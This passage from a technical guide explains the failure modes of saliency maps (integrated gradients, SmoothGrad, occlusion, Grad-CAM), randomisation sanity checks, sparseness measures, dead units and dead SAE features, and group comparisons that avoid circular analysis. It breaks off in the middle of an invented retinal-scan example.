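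Integrated gradients can also give a zero score to an input that the unit needs. For min(x₁, x₂) at (1, 3) with baseline (0, 0), the method gives x₁ a score of 1 and x₂ a score of 0, because x₁ is the smaller value all along the straight line from the baseline to the input. But setting x₂ to 0 would reduce the output to 0. Sundararajan and colleagues compare this result with that of a method from economics, which splits the credit equally, and consider the choice between the two somewhat subjective.

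### SmoothGrad and occlusion change the input

SmoothGrad averages the gradient over n noisy copies of the input:

M̂(x) = (1/n) Σ_k M(x + ε_k), with each ε_k drawn from N(0, σ²)

Smilkov and colleagues found that noise of 10% to 20% of the pixel range worked well on a large image classifier, and that using more than about 50 copies made little visible difference. They averaged the maps to remove visual noise, but averaging can also produce a nonzero map when the input is just below a unit's threshold. With σ = 0.1, the noise pushes v over its threshold in about 36% of copies of (0.6, 0.6), so the average map is about (0.72, 0.72). At (0.2, 0.3) it almost never does, and the map stays blank. SmoothGrad therefore distinguishes two inputs at which the plain gradient of v is blank. It doesn't help with f at x = 2, because the nearest point with a nonzero slope is ten standard deviations away.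 Gradients with opposite signs can also cancel in the average.

Occlusion doesn't use gradients. It covers one patch at a time and records the change in activation:

O(p) = a(x) − a(x with patch p covered)

Zeiler and Fergus slid a grey square across images and recorded both the probability of the correct class and the total activity in one channel of the top convolutional layer. The channel's activity dropped sharply when the square covered the region that DeconvNet had highlighted, which supported those maps. The two measurements sometimes differed in which region mattered most, so a map of the class score does not reliably show what a unit responds to. In a photograph of a car, for example, the channel responded most to text on the bodywork, while the classifier was most sensitive to the wheel.

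Setting x to 0 gives f at x = 2 a score of 1, because the step is large enough to leave the flat region. A silent ReLU unit cannot have a positive score, but covering a part of the input that suppresses the unit may activate it and produce a negative score. A display that shows only drops in activation would hide that negative score.

Occlusion can give a blank map when the image contains redundant evidence. For example, the output of max(x₁, x₂) at (1, 1) stays at 1 when either input alone is set to 0, so both inputs score zero even though the output depends only on them. Similarly, a unit that responds to eyes may have a blank map for a face because either eye alone is enough to produce the same activation. A larger patch helps if it covers both eyes. A grey patch over a grey part of the image also changes nothing, so the fill colour needs to vary.

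### Grad-CAM

Grad-CAM, from Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues (2016), in *Grad-CAM*, combines the activation maps of a convolutional layer. Let A^k be the activation map of channel k, with Z positions, and y the target, usually a class score before the softmax:

α_k = (1/Z) Σ_ij ∂y/∂A^k_ij
L = ReLU(Σ_k α_k A^k)

The weight α_k is the average effect of channel k on the target. The resulting map is a coarse grid, for example 14 × 14, which the plotting code stretches over the image. Selvaraju and colleagues added the final ReLU to keep only regions that support the class. Without it, the maps sometimes highlighted other objects and located the target less accurately. The target can be any differentiable activation, including that of a hidden unit in a later layer.

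Negative values can disappear in the final ReLU, which blanks the whole map if the weighted sum is negative everywhere, or in the average over positions. Ralekar, Choudhary and colleagues (2021), in *Understanding Character Recognition using Visual Explanations*, point out that a channel with a negative average weight counts against the class everywhere, including at positions where it raises the score. Suppose a single channel has activations of 4 and 0 at two positions, and the target is y = A₁ − 3A₂. The target's value is 4, all of it from the first position. But the average weight is (1 − 3)/2 = −1, so the weighted sum is (−4, 0) and the map is blank.

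If a network averages each channel over the image and then applies one linear layer, a blank map means that the class score is no higher than its bias. Every position in a channel has the same gradient, so the map's entries before the ReLU add up to the score minus the bias, and in a blank map none of these entries is positive. The class can still have a high probability, because a softmax depends only on differences between scores. For example, if one digit scores −2 and the other nine each score −12, the first has a probability of about 0.9996.

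Francesco Grimaldi reported a blank map of this sort in the PyTorch forum thread *GradCam*. A small network had correctly classified an image of a handwritten 4 with a probability of 0.999, but the maps for "4" and "9" were both blank. When he removed the final ReLU from his own implementation, values as low as about −50 appeared for "4" and about −14 for "9", so the ReLU had erased a strong negative map. One reply suggested that the gradients were mostly negative, perhaps because the output was saturated, and advised looking at the gradients and activations separately, but the thread ends without establishing the cause. Saturation doesn't explain the negative values well, since it pushes gradients towards zero. A plausible cause is that Grad-CAM averages gradients across positions, because this network passes a 9 × 9 grid of 24 channels to fully connected layers, where each position has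 its own weights. Another is a negative class score. Printing the score and the gradients at the active positions would have distinguished these two causes.

Grimaldi suggested taking absolute values instead of applying the ReLU, but this would make regions that oppose the class look like support for it, so keeping the signs is better. Selvaraju and colleagues show opposing regions with what they call a counterfactual explanation, which negates the gradients before averaging. If the ordinary map is blank but the counterfactual one isn't, the ReLU erased the evidence. If both are blank, the weighted sum was zero everywhere.

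Selvaraju and colleagues used near-blank maps as evidence that a class was absent. In one test, they took a classifier's five most likely classes for each image and treated a map with a low maximum as rejecting the class. Grad-CAM scored 70.58%, against 60.30% for an earlier method. The score combines correct rejections with correct locations, so it doesn't show how often a near-blank map was wrong. Their test with adversarial images shows that a map with clear structure doesn't mean the network gives the class a high probability. They altered a picture of a dog and a cat until the network gave "airliner" a probability above 0.9999 and "boxer" about 10⁻²⁰, but the Grad-CAM map for "boxer" still located the dog.

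### The three cases compared

The table gives the signed scores. For Grad-CAM, the hidden ReLU counts as a channel with one position.

| Method | Saturated f at 2 (activation 1) | Suppressed w at (1, 1) (activation 0.5) | Near miss v at (0.6, 0.6) (activation 0) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain gradient | blank | (−1, −1) | blank |
| DeconvNet, starting from 1 | blank | blank | (2, 2) |
| Guided backpropagation | blank | blank | blank |
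| Gradient times input | blank | (−1, −1) | blank |
| Integrated gradients, baseline zero | 1 | (−0.5, −0.5) | blank |
| SmoothGrad, σ = 0.1 | blank | (−1, −1) | (0.72, 0.72) |
| Occlusion, one input at a time set to 0 | 1 | (−1, −1) | blank |
| Grad-CAM | blank | blank | blank |

No method has a non-blank map in all three cases, but SmoothGrad and occlusion together cover them all.

### Detailed maps that say little about the unit

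A map can also be full of structure that has little to do with the chosen unit. Mahendran and Vedaldi's *Salient deconvolutional networks* (2016) compared eight ways of running a network backwards, each combining one of two rules for max-pooling with one of four for the ReLU. These included the plain gradient, DeconvNet and a hybrid close to guided backpropagation. Applying a ReLU to the backward signal made the biggest difference to how the maps looked, producing object edges where methods without it produced a blur.

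Mahendran and Vedaldi then kept the image fixed and changed the unit. In AlexNet, they replaced the most active neuron with a random one, and then with a random mixture of all the neurons in the layer. The maps barely changed, especially in deep layers. Most of the picture came from information that the backward pass reuses from the forward pass, namely which ReLUs were active and which positions max-pooling selected. This information depends on the image and is the same for every unit above those layers. They chose only random neurons whose maps weren't blank, so their result concerns the detail in a map, and whether a map is blank may still depend on the unit.

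The maps were still good at finding objects. Mahendran and Vedaldi used them to separate foreground objects from backgrounds in 4,276 images. On AlexNet, overlap with the true outlines was 57% for the plain gradient, 48% for DeconvNet and 46% for a fixed blob in the centre of the image. So a deep unit's map may outline the main object whatever the unit responds to. If the images in group B contain drusen and the unit is active on them, its maps may show drusen merely because the scans do.

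Nie, Zhang and Patel (2018), in *A Theoretical Explanation for Perplexing Behaviors of Backpropagation-based Visualizations*, explained why guided backpropagation redraws the image. They analysed a network with one convolutional layer of random filters, a ReLU and a fully connected layer with random weights. At an image patch y, the open gates belong to filters that happen to point in roughly the same direction as y. If the filter weights are normal with standard deviation c, the average of those filters is

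E[filter | filter · y > 0] = √(2/π) · c · y/‖y‖

which is the patch itself, rescaled. Guided backpropagation adds up these filters with positive weights only, so with enough filters it returns approximately the input image, whichever class it started from. The plain gradient uses weights of both signs, which cancel on average and leave noise. DeconvNet also gives noise here, because it ignores the gates. Adding max-pooling makes it behave like guided backpropagation, since the winning positions usually have open gates.

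Small filters matter for this effect because a small patch needs fewer random filters to reconstruct. In experiments by Nie and colleagues, a fully connected network with 70,000 hidden units gave a worse picture than a convolutional one with 64 filters. Training only partly changes the result. The trained filters remove some patches, such as those without edges, so the map becomes a partial copy of the image.

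Nie and colleagues also tested a trained classifier, VGG-16. For each of 10,000 images, they picked two classes at random and measured the distance between the two classes' saliency maps. The distance was much larger for the plain gradient than for guided backpropagation or DeconvNet. They then altered a picture of a panda imperceptibly so that the network labelled it "busby". This changed the gradient map a great deal but hardly changed the other two.

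For the plain gradient, the result from Nie and colleagues seems to contradict Mahendran and Vedaldi, who saw little change in deep layers. Mahendran and Vedaldi judged the maps by eye, whereas Nie and colleagues measured differences pixel by pixel. Both are probably right, with the broad outline staying in place while individual values and signs change. A comparison of gradient maps between units should therefore include the pixel values as well as the maps' appearance.

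### Randomisation tests

In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) turned this concern into two tests for any saliency method. In the parameter test, they randomised a trained network's weights layer by layer, from the output down, and compared each new map with the original. They also randomised single layers while leaving the rest intact. In the label test, they shuffled the training labels and trained a new network until it had memorised more than 95% of them. This network has learned nothing about the real classes, so maps that explain how images relate to labels should change.

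"Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps" applies the parameter test to a large ImageNet classifier and to small networks trained on digits or pictures of clothing, and the label test to the small networks only. Maps from the plain gradient and Grad-CAM changed in both tests. In the parameter test, maps from guided backpropagation and its combination with Grad-CAM stayed almost the same however many layers were randomised. In the label test, the guided maps changed visibly but still highlighted plausible parts of the digit.

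Adebayo and colleagues tested integrated gradients and gradient times input by randomising a network's layers, starting from the top. A bird remained recognisable in the maps after several blocks of the network had become random. The rank correlation with the original map also stayed high when they took absolute values, but with the signs kept, it fell to about zero almost as soon as they randomised the top layers. Multiplying by the input explains this result, since even random gradients leave the bird's outline when multiplied by its pixels. The effect is strongest for digits on a background of zeros, where a blank background and a visible digit may reflect the image alone.

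An edge detector, which uses no network, produced pictures strikingly similar to some saliency maps. Adebayo and colleagues traced part of the resemblance to convolution. In a network with one 3 × 3 filter, a ReLU and a sum over positions, the gradient at a pixel depends only on which of the nine surrounding ReLU outputs are positive. This pattern is constant within a uniform region and changes at edges, so even a random filter gives a map that traces edges.

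Later papers still use these tests but have found limits to what they can prove. *Sanity Checks for Saliency Methods Explaining Object Detectors* (2023) applies both to networks that locate objects, and *Disentangling Visual Transformers* (2025) uses layer-by-layer randomisation as a control for a newer type of image network. *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks* (2022) shows that maps of random noise easily score well, since noise never resembles the original map. A map may also score well for changing even when the randomisation has hardly affected the network's output. According to *Generating detailed saliency maps using model-agnostic methods* (2022), methods such as occlusion satisfy the tests by design, because they use only the network's outputs. Failing the test is therefore a good reason to reject a method for this purpose, but a method that passes can still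 produce incorrect maps.

### A procedure for checking a blank map

1. **Set the threshold and colour scale before looking at any maps.** Adebayo and colleagues rescaled each map to run from −1 to 1, which is fine for comparing shapes but makes a nearly blank map look as vivid as any other. Maps from groups A and B need one shared scale for each method. Occlusion scores are in units of activation, so a threshold might be 1% of the unit's 99th-percentile activation. Integrated gradients have the same units but spread them over many entries. An activation of 10 spread evenly over a 224 × 224 colour image gives each entry less than 0.0001, so the scores need adding up over patches first.

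2. **Use two methods of different kinds, and keep the signs.** SmoothGrad and occlusion are a reasonable pair. If only SmoothGrad is blank, the unit is probably saturated. If only occlusion is blank, the input may be a near miss or contain spare evidence. If both are blank, the unit may still be saturated by two copies of the same object, which a larger patch can reveal.

3. **Repeat the maps with random weights.** Layers above a hidden unit have no effect on its map, so the randomisation has to include the unit's own layer or those below it. A random network may also silence the unit, and the resulting blank map would wrongly count as a change caused by losing what the network had learned. Several random draws are therefore necessary, along with the unit's activation in each. Rank correlation is undefined for a blank map, so the useful comparison is the share of blank maps in each group.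 If random units are also blank on A more often than on B, the images themselves, for instance their brightness, may explain the difference.

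## Measuring how sparsely a unit responds

Measuring how often a unit is silent requires many inputs. The result depends on which inputs the dataset contains, what counts as one input, and which formula summarises the activations.

### What to record

The basic record is a table with one row per input and two numbers per unit, the activation and the pre-activation. The sparseness measures need only the activation, but the pre-activation helps explain why a unit is silent.

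The record should also state which dataset was used and how the inputs were chosen, because a unit that is silent on 95% of the photographs in one dataset could be active on most retinal scans. *Deep Learning Predicts Correlation between a Functional Signature of Higher Visual Areas* (Zhuang, Wang and colleagues, 2017), for example, measured sparseness on 2,000 images picked at random from ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs.

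A convolutional channel's zeros can be counted per position or per image. A channel with a 7 × 7 grid that is active at exactly one position in every image is zero at 98% of positions but never silent for a whole image. Zhuang and colleagues counted every position as a separate unit, which gives 290,400 units in the first layer of AlexNet (96 filters, each with a 55 × 55 grid). The count per image is usually more useful for inferring what a filter has specialised in. A filter that detects eyes should be zero at most positions in a picture of a face, and those zeros don't mean that few images contain eyes.

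Language models raise the same problem with tokens and documents. Suppose an SAE feature has a 0.1% chance of being active on each token, independently of the others. A 1,000-token document then has a 63% chance of containing at least one active token, so the feature's silent rate is 99.9% over tokens but only 37% over documents. Real features tend to be active in clusters, which makes the difference smaller, but the two rates still aren't comparable.

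### The measures and a ten-input example

Let r₁, …, rₙ be a unit's activations on n inputs. The silent rate is the share of inputs on which the activation is at or below a threshold ε:

silent rate = (number of inputs with rᵢ ≤ ε) / n

For a ReLU unit, ε can be zero. For a unit that can output negative values, such as a GELU, the comparison should use the absolute value of rᵢ.

Lifetime sparseness measures how unevenly the unit's activity is spread over the inputs:

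S = (1 − (Σr/n)² / (Σr²/n)) / (1 − 1/n)

The fraction in the numerator is the squared mean of the activations divided by the mean of their squares. It equals 1 if all the activations are the same, which gives S = 0, and 1/n if only one input has a non-zero activation, which gives S = 1. Zhuang and colleagues leave out the division by 1 − 1/n. This lowers the maximum of S only to 0.9995 with 2,000 images, but would lower it to 0.9 with ten inputs.

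Population sparseness uses the same formula, except that r₁, …, rₙ are the activations of n different units on one input.

Three other measures are common:

kurtosis = mean of (r − r̄)⁴ / (mean of (r − r̄)²)², where r̄ is the mean activation
Hoyer sparsity = (√n − Σ|r| / √(Σr²)) / (√n − 1)
participation ratio = (Σr)² / Σr²

Kurtosis is high when a few activations lie far from the mean. Some software subtracts 3 from it so that a normal distribution scores 0. Hoyer sparsity runs from 0 to 1, like S. The participation ratio is the effective number of inputs over which the unit's activity is spread. *Feature Starvation as Geometric Instability in Sparse Autoencoders* (Chaudhry, Yano and Monod, 2026) applies the same formula to the average activations of an SAE's features to estimate how many features the activity is spread over.

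Names for sparsity measures vary between papers. *Biologically Inspired Mechanisms for Facilitating Grokking in Multilayer Perceptrons* (Leon, 2026) uses "lifetime sparsity" for the average silent rate, so comparing numbers from two papers requires checking their formulas first.

The table compares four units over ten inputs. The first three have an activation of 4 on one, five and ten inputs respectively, and 0 on the rest. The fourth has an activation of 4 on one input and 0.04 on the other nine.

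| Measure | 4 on one input | 4 on five inputs | 4 on all ten | 4 on one, 0.04 on nine |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Silent rate (ε = 0) | 90% | 50% | 0% | 0% |
| Lifetime sparseness S | 1 | 0.56 | 0 | 0.98 |
| Kurtosis | 8.1 | 1 | undefined | 8.1 |
| Hoyer sparsity | 1 | 0.43 | 0 | 0.96 |
| Participation ratio | 1 | 5 | 10 | 1.2 |

For the unit that is active on five inputs, the mean is 2 and the mean of the squares is 8. The fraction is therefore 4/8, and S = 0.5/0.9 = 0.56.

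The silent rate depends on the threshold used, and the fourth unit's rises from 0% at a threshold of zero to 90% at 0.1. The other four measures hardly distinguish this unit from the first, but they do not reflect the overall scale of the activations. Dividing all of a unit's activations by 1,000 leaves these measures unchanged, so a unit whose activation never exceeds 0.004 can have a perfect sparseness score.

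Kurtosis also doesn't distinguish units that are rarely on from units that are rarely off. A unit with an activation of 4 on nine inputs and 0 on the tenth has a kurtosis of 8.1 too, although its silent rate is only 10%.

For non-negative activations, S, Hoyer sparsity and the participation ratio (PR) all carry the same information:

S = (n − PR) / (n − 1)
Hoyer sparsity = (√n − √PR) / (√n − 1)

These measures always rank units in the same order on a given dataset, so their agreement isn't extra evidence. Reporting S with the silent rate and its threshold is more informative.

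The formula for S doesn't work with negative activations. If a unit alternates between +1 and −1 over ten inputs, its mean is zero and S is 1.11, above the supposed maximum, even though the unit responds equally strongly to every input. Taking absolute values first avoids this.

### Sparseness uses no labels

Suppose the ten inputs are retinal scans, five with drusen and five without. One unit has an activation of 4 on all five drusen scans and 0 on the rest. Another has an activation of 4 on three drusen scans and two scans without drusen, and 0 on the rest. Both units have S = 0.56 and the same value for every other measure in the table.

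None of the formulas uses the inputs' categories, so shuffling the activations among the inputs doesn't change the score. A sparseness score can show that a unit responds to few inputs, but not whether those inputs have anything in common. Testing that requires computing the silent rate separately for each category.

### Ordinary ReLU units already look sparse

A high score also needs a baseline. A ReLU unit whose pre-activations follow a normal distribution centred on zero is silent on half of all inputs, and its lifetime sparseness S over a large dataset is 1 − 1/π, or about 0.68. Lowering its bias by one standard deviation of the pre-activation makes it silent on 84% of inputs and raises S to 0.91. The weights are unchanged, so the unit still measures the same combination of inputs, but with a higher threshold.

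Zhuang and colleagues found sparse responses in AlexNet and VggNet, another image classifier, although neither network was explicitly trained to be sparse. They attribute this partly to the ReLU. When they trained a version of AlexNet with a sigmoid instead, a smooth function that is always above zero, its responses were much less sparse. They also report that networks with random weights had similar response sparseness to trained ones. An untrained copy of the network, run on the same inputs, is therefore a good baseline for the trained network's scores.

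### Lifetime and population sparseness can disagree

"Sparse" can describe a unit that responds to few inputs or a layer in which few units respond to each input. Each of the three layers below has four units and receives four inputs, and every response has a strength of 4. The scores exclude units that never respond and inputs that no unit responds to, because the formula gives 0/0 for them.

| Layer | Lifetime sparseness | Population sparseness |
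|---|---|---|
| All four units respond to input 1 and to nothing else | 1 | 0 |
| Unit 1 responds to every input, and the others are silent | 0 | 1 |
| Each unit responds to a different input | 1 | 1 |

The average silent rate over all units is 75% in each of the three layers, so reporting only that a layer is "75% sparse" doesn't show which of these patterns it has.

Willmore, Bulstrode and Tolhurst (2012), in *Contrast normalization contributes to a biologically-plausible model of receptive-field development*, describe a model that resembles the first layer. They trained 256 model neurons on patches of photographs, with each neuron learning independently. The neurons responded sparsely, but most learned the same dominant features, so the layer represented a few features redundantly and missed much of the rest. The researchers then divided each neuron's response by a term that grows with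 the activity of the whole layer. This made the neurons compete, and they developed a much wider range of preferred orientations.

High lifetime sparseness doesn't mean that the units in a layer respond to different inputs, because several units can respond to the same few. If several units look specialised, comparing which inputs activate each of them shows whether they are copies.

### Sparseness can fall while a network learns a sparse code

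A study of models of the visual cortex gives a reason to be cautious about treating a rise in sparseness during training as a sign that units are specialising. Sparse coding is the hypothesis that neurons represent stimuli accurately with as little activity as possible, so one would expect activity to become sparser as a network learns such a code. But in recordings from young ferrets, activity in the visual cortex became less sparse as the animals matured, which seemed to contradict the hypothesis.

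Zylberberg and DeWeese (2013), in *Sparse Coding Models Can Exhibit Decreasing Sparseness while Learning Sparse Codes*, tested whether this really was a contradiction. They trained a network of model neurons on natural images. Each neuron adjusted its firing threshold to keep its average activity near a target, and the neurons learned to inhibit one another. In one simulation, which started with high thresholds and strong inhibition, lifetime sparseness, population sparseness and the share of inactive neurons all fell during training, while the neurons learned to respond to edges at particular places and angles. In a second simulation, which started with lower thresholds and weaker inhibition, all three measures rose.

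The two networks ended with very similar sparseness and matched recorded macaque neurons about equally well. Zylberberg and DeWeese got the same two trends from an older sparse coding model by changing only the size of its random initial weights. In these models, sparseness rose or fell during training depending on whether the network started below or above its final level. A silent rate that rises during training could likewise just mean that the network started with dense activity.

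The sparseness values also depended on how they measured activity. To imitate the ferret recordings, they summed the activity of groups of eight neurons and counted a group as active only if it produced more than four spikes. A higher threshold would have given higher sparseness. They also consider lifetime sparseness somewhat ambiguous, because it varies with the length of the time window used to measure each response.

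### The recording method can change apparent selectivity

A large comparison of two methods for recording neurons illustrates how much the way a unit's activity is measured can affect the results. Electrodes detect a neuron's individual spikes, while calcium imaging detects the fluorescence of a protein that responds to the calcium entering the cell when it fires. *Reconciling functional differences in populations of neurons* (Siegle, Ledochowitsch et al., 2021) compared 11,030 neurons recorded with electrodes and 41,578 recorded with imaging, all from the visual cortex of mice shown the same kinds of stimuli.

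Imaging and electrode recordings agreed on which stimuli neurons preferred, but imaging gave higher lifetime sparseness and a smaller share of responsive neurons. Differences in cortical layer, running behaviour and the genetic modification needed for imaging did not explain the disagreement.

Much of the difference in sparseness came from how calcium signals combine. A quick burst of four spikes can produce a far larger signal than four isolated spikes, although an electrode recording shows four in both cases. When Siegle and colleagues converted the electrode data into simulated calcium signals, nearly every neuron became more selective. The distance between the two distributions of lifetime sparseness, on a scale from 0 (identical) to 1 (no overlap), fell from 0.41 to 0.14. The conversion did not close the gap in responsiveness, which narrowed only when the comparison excluded neurons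 with little activity or with signals contaminated by their neighbours. This suggests that electrodes tend to miss quiet neurons or merge them with others.

The same arithmetic applies to artificial units. Activations of 1, 2, 3 and 4 on four inputs give S = 0.22. Squaring them gives 1, 4, 9 and 16, which raises S to 0.49 but keeps the inputs in the same order. Measuring a unit after a nonlinearity instead of before it can therefore change its sparseness without changing which inputs activate it most.

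The threshold for counting events also affects measured selectivity. Siegle and colleagues used two algorithms to extract events from one imaged neuron's fluorescence. The neuron's orientation selectivity score was 0.91 with the stricter algorithm and 0.45 with the more permissive one, which also picked up many small events. Filtering out the small events brought the two scores into agreement. However, matching the electrode data on selectivity required a different threshold from matching it on responsiveness.

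For an artificial unit, it is sensible to compute the silent rate at several thresholds, such as 0, 0.1%, 1% and 10% of the unit's 99th-percentile activation. If the rate jumps from 5% to 90% within that range, the unit has many weak responses and is "mostly silent" only if those are ignored. If a unit responds so rarely that its 99th percentile is zero, its largest activation is a better reference. A fixed cut-off for every network is less reliable; Leon, for example, used 10⁻⁴ for one task and 10⁻⁷ for another.

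### Telling a dead unit from a rare one

A dead unit is silent on every input it could meet. No finite sample of silent inputs establishes that, but it does limit how often the unit can respond. If a unit responds to a fraction p of inputs, the chance that it stays silent on n independent inputs is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% gives the 95% upper bound on p:

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

If a unit responds to none of 3,000 inputs, the 95% upper confidence bound on its response rate is about 0.1%. With only ten inputs the bound is 26%, so a unit that responds to a quarter of the dataset could still produce ten blank maps in a row.

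The inputs must be independent and come from the population of interest. Three thousand tokens from ten documents may provide little more information than ten independent inputs, and a unit that is silent on any number of normal retinal scans may still respond to drusen. When many units are tested, some can look dead by chance. If 1,000 units each respond to 0.1% of inputs, about 50 of them will be silent throughout a sample of 3,000.

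Measuring features of large SAEs requires much bigger samples. A feature that activates on one token in 100,000 has a 37% chance of never activating in a sample of 100,000 tokens, and it takes about 300,000 tokens to reduce that chance to 5%. The average feature in the largest Claude 3 Sonnet SAE activates even less often.

The weights and bias are sometimes enough to prove that a unit is dead. If each input to a ReLU unit lies between 0 and 1, its pre-activation can't exceed the bias plus the sum of the positive weights. With weights 2 and −1 and a bias of −3, the maximum is −1, so the unit can never respond. For deeper units this bound is often too loose to help, because it is calculated as if the lower units could all take their most favourable values at once.

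Dead units should be counted separately because they can dominate a layer's average silent rate. Leon trained networks with 1,000 hidden neurons on two small classification tasks. The first task was to multiply three signs hidden among 40. In one version of the network for this task, the average silent rate was 86.3%, but 83.3% of the neurons were dead, so the rest were silent on only about 18% of inputs on average. The second task was to sort points from noisy clusters. In one version of the network for this task, the average silent rate was 83.6%, with no dead neurons. The two averages were similar even though the first network had a few broadly active neurons and the second had many that looked selective.

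If a ReLU unit outputs zero on every training input, its gradient is also zero, so gradient descent can't reactivate it by updating its own weights. It can still become active again if the layers below it change, so a unit called "dead" during training has often only been inactive so far.

### Dead features in sparse autoencoders

Chaudhry and colleagues count an SAE feature as dead if its activation stays at or below a tiny threshold for 10,000 training steps, a window of ten to fifty million tokens. They also recorded which features were inactive throughout a single batch, but found this noisy because rare features often looked dead. For example, a feature that is active on one token in 10,000 has a 66% chance of being inactive throughout a batch of 4,096 tokens. They also measured how many features that were dead in one window became active in the next.

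Even with the long window, the dead share varied greatly with the model and the training method. A TopK SAE keeps only the k largest activations for each input and sets the rest to zero. With 32 active features per token, 13.9% of the SAE's features were dead on Pythia 70M, a small language model, and 88.0% were dead on the much larger Llama 3.1 8B, where the SAE had 131,072 features. An alternative training penalty reduced the Llama share to 55.4%, but the resulting SAE explained only 20% of the variance in the model's activations, compared with 50.5% for TopK, so a lower dead share alone does not mean that an SAE is better. Chaudhry and colleagues suspect that some of the remaining dead features are highly specialised and would need longer training to activate.

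SAE features can also die for a reason unrelated to rare concepts. Simon, Adams and Zou (2026), in *On the Relationship Between Activation Outliers and Feature Death in Sparse Autoencoders*, trained SAEs with the same architecture and training settings on activations from different networks. Almost no features were dead on GPT-2, an early language model, but 72% were dead on AlphaFold3, which predicts the structures of proteins and other biological molecules. The difference had to come from the activations.

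In the layers with many dead features, some dimensions of the activations had a large value that barely changed from input to input. Let x be the layer's activations on one input, μ their average over all inputs and wᵢ the weights of feature i. Before training, when the biases are zero, the feature's pre-activation is

zᵢ = wᵢ · μ + wᵢ · (x − μ)

Only the second term depends on the input. Suppose one dimension is always about 1,000 while the others vary around zero with a standard deviation of about 1. A weight of 0.01 on the large dimension adds 10 to every pre-activation, which is enough to keep the feature on for every input, while a weight of −0.01 subtracts 10 and keeps it off. The random sign of one initial weight therefore determines whether the feature is always on or always off.

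Simon and colleagues summarise the size of this offset as γ = ‖μ‖/‖σ‖, where σ holds the standard deviation of each dimension. A feature never gets above zero if its constant term is more negative than the largest upward swing of its varying term. Assuming normal distributions, the probability of this is

P(never above zero) = Φ(−C/γ)

where Φ is the standard normal distribution function and C is about 4.26 for a sample of 100,000 inputs. The formula gives 0.001% at γ = 1, 20% at γ = 5 and 39% at γ = 15, and it approaches 50% as γ grows. By symmetry, the same share of features is above zero on every input. At γ = 15, which is roughly the value for AlphaFold3, only about 22% of features would switch on and off with the input.

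A TopK SAE has even more dead features, because a feature with a positive pre-activation is still dead if it never ranks among the top k. With 64 active features out of 8,192, the corresponding formula gives 98% dead at γ = 15, and Simon and colleagues measured 98% on AlphaFold3 before training. Across 454 combinations of models and layers, γ had a rank correlation of 0.89 with the share of features dead under the TopK rule, and 0.82 with the share whose pre-activation was never above zero.

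Training revives some of these features, but slowly. In experiments on synthetic data with γ = 20, the features that had only fallen outside the top k became active again within about 200,000 steps. The ones with permanently negative pre-activations recovered only as training adjusted the SAE's bias to cancel the offset, and they never recovered when the bias was frozen. With γ at 30 or more, 75% to 90% of features were still dead after two million steps.

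The most direct test removed the offset by starting the bias at the centre of the activations. This cut the share of dead features before training from 98% to under 5% on AlphaFold3, and from 83% to nearly zero on ESM3, a protein model. It also made the features more useful. On ESM3, an SAE with 2,048 features and a centred start captured 100 of 187 known biological concepts, while an uncentred one with 8,192 features captured 73. Rare inputs did not explain the dead features in the uncentred SAE.

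Centring failed on one model, the genomic model Evo1, where 73% of features were still dead before training. Four of the 4,096 principal directions in its activations accounted for 99% of the variance, so features aligned with those directions always outranked the others. Rescaling the directions to equal variance eliminated the dead features.

Pre-activations help separate these cases. For a feature that is silent throughout a large sample, the largest pre-activation shows whether it ever rose above zero but was excluded because other features had larger values, came close to zero, or stayed far below. A mean many standard deviations below zero suggests an offset, although a feature for a very rare concept can look the same until an input contains that concept. For an always-on feature, the mean and spread of the pre-activation show how much of its activity is constant. If the mean is 10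 and the standard deviation is 1, almost all of the activation is the same on every input, even though the saliency maps may be full of structure.

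## Comparing responses across groups of inputs

A unit's silent rate is evidence about whether the unit specialises in drusen only if the rate differs between scans with and without drusen. Even then, the difference may come from chance or from something else that differs between the two groups, and an untrained network may show it too.

### Designing the comparison

The feature needs a written definition before anyone looks at the unit's responses. For drusen, this could be "at least one deposit that two graders marked independently". In practice, people often choose the feature afterwards, by looking through the images whose maps aren't blank and naming what they have in common. Any collection of images has something in common, so the same images can't also be used to test whether the unit responds to that feature. *Inference conditional on selection* (2026), a review of the statistics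 of this problem, calls this double dipping, which means using the same data to choose a question and to answer it.

Group B then contains images with the feature and group A images without it. The groups should match on everything else that could change the unit's response. Baek, Song and colleagues (2021), in *Face detection in untrained deep neural networks*, looked for units that respond to faces. They used greyscale images of faces, hands, horns, flowers and chairs with similar luminance, contrast, size and position, on scrambled, unrecognisable backgrounds. For a related experiment, *Invariance of object detection in untrained deep neural networks* adjusted the pixel values of objects and backgrounds to the same distribution (mean 127.5, standard deviation 51).

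Matching the groups on too many features can remove the difference the unit responds to. Drusen, for example, make a layer of the retina bumpy, and the unit might respond to that bumpiness. A reasonable rule is to match the groups on whatever would stay the same if the drusen disappeared, such as the scanner, the noise level and the brightness of the surrounding tissue.

Texts in different groups need to have similar lengths, because a longer text has more chances to produce a high activation. Ma, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Identify Reasoning Features in Language Models?*, compared texts that contain step-by-step reasoning with texts that don't. They used each SAE feature's largest activation in a text, which depends less on length than a sum would but is still affected by it.

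Wording is harder to match. Written reasoning is full of words like "wait" and "therefore", and a feature that responds to "wait" will distinguish reasoning from other text without representing reasoning. For each of 22 combinations of model, layer and dataset, Ma and colleagues took the 100 features that differed most between the two groups and inserted a few of each feature's most activating words into texts without reasoning. This activated 45% to 90% of the features, depending on the combination. They tried several ways of inserting the words and counted each feature's strongest response, which probably raises these shares a little. Even so, the difference between groups was weak evidence that a feature represented reasoning.

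Researchers should also choose units on one half of the images and test them on the other. Suppose a layer has 4,096 units that respond independently, and each is silent on half of all images regardless of group. With 100 images per group in the first half, the unit that favours B most will typically show a gap of about 25 percentage points by chance, but its expected gap on the second half is zero.

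Neuroscientists have long known of this problem, which Kriegeskorte, Simmons and colleagues (2009) described in *Circular analysis in systems neuroscience*. A simulation on the website of the MRC CBU, a brain research centre in Cambridge, selects a brain region by comparing conditions A and D, then compares A with B in the same data. The second comparison gives a significant difference (p < 0.01), although the true difference is zero. Selecting the region with independent data removes the distortion.

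### An invented example with 200 images per group

The numbers in this example are invented. Group A has 200 scans without drusen, and group B has 200 with drusen. A researcher has used other scans to choose a ReLU unit. The unit's gradient map is blank for 150 scans in A and 90 in B. In the forward pass, the unit is active on 10 of those 150 scans and none of those 90, so it is silent on 140 scans in A (70%) and 90 in B (45%).

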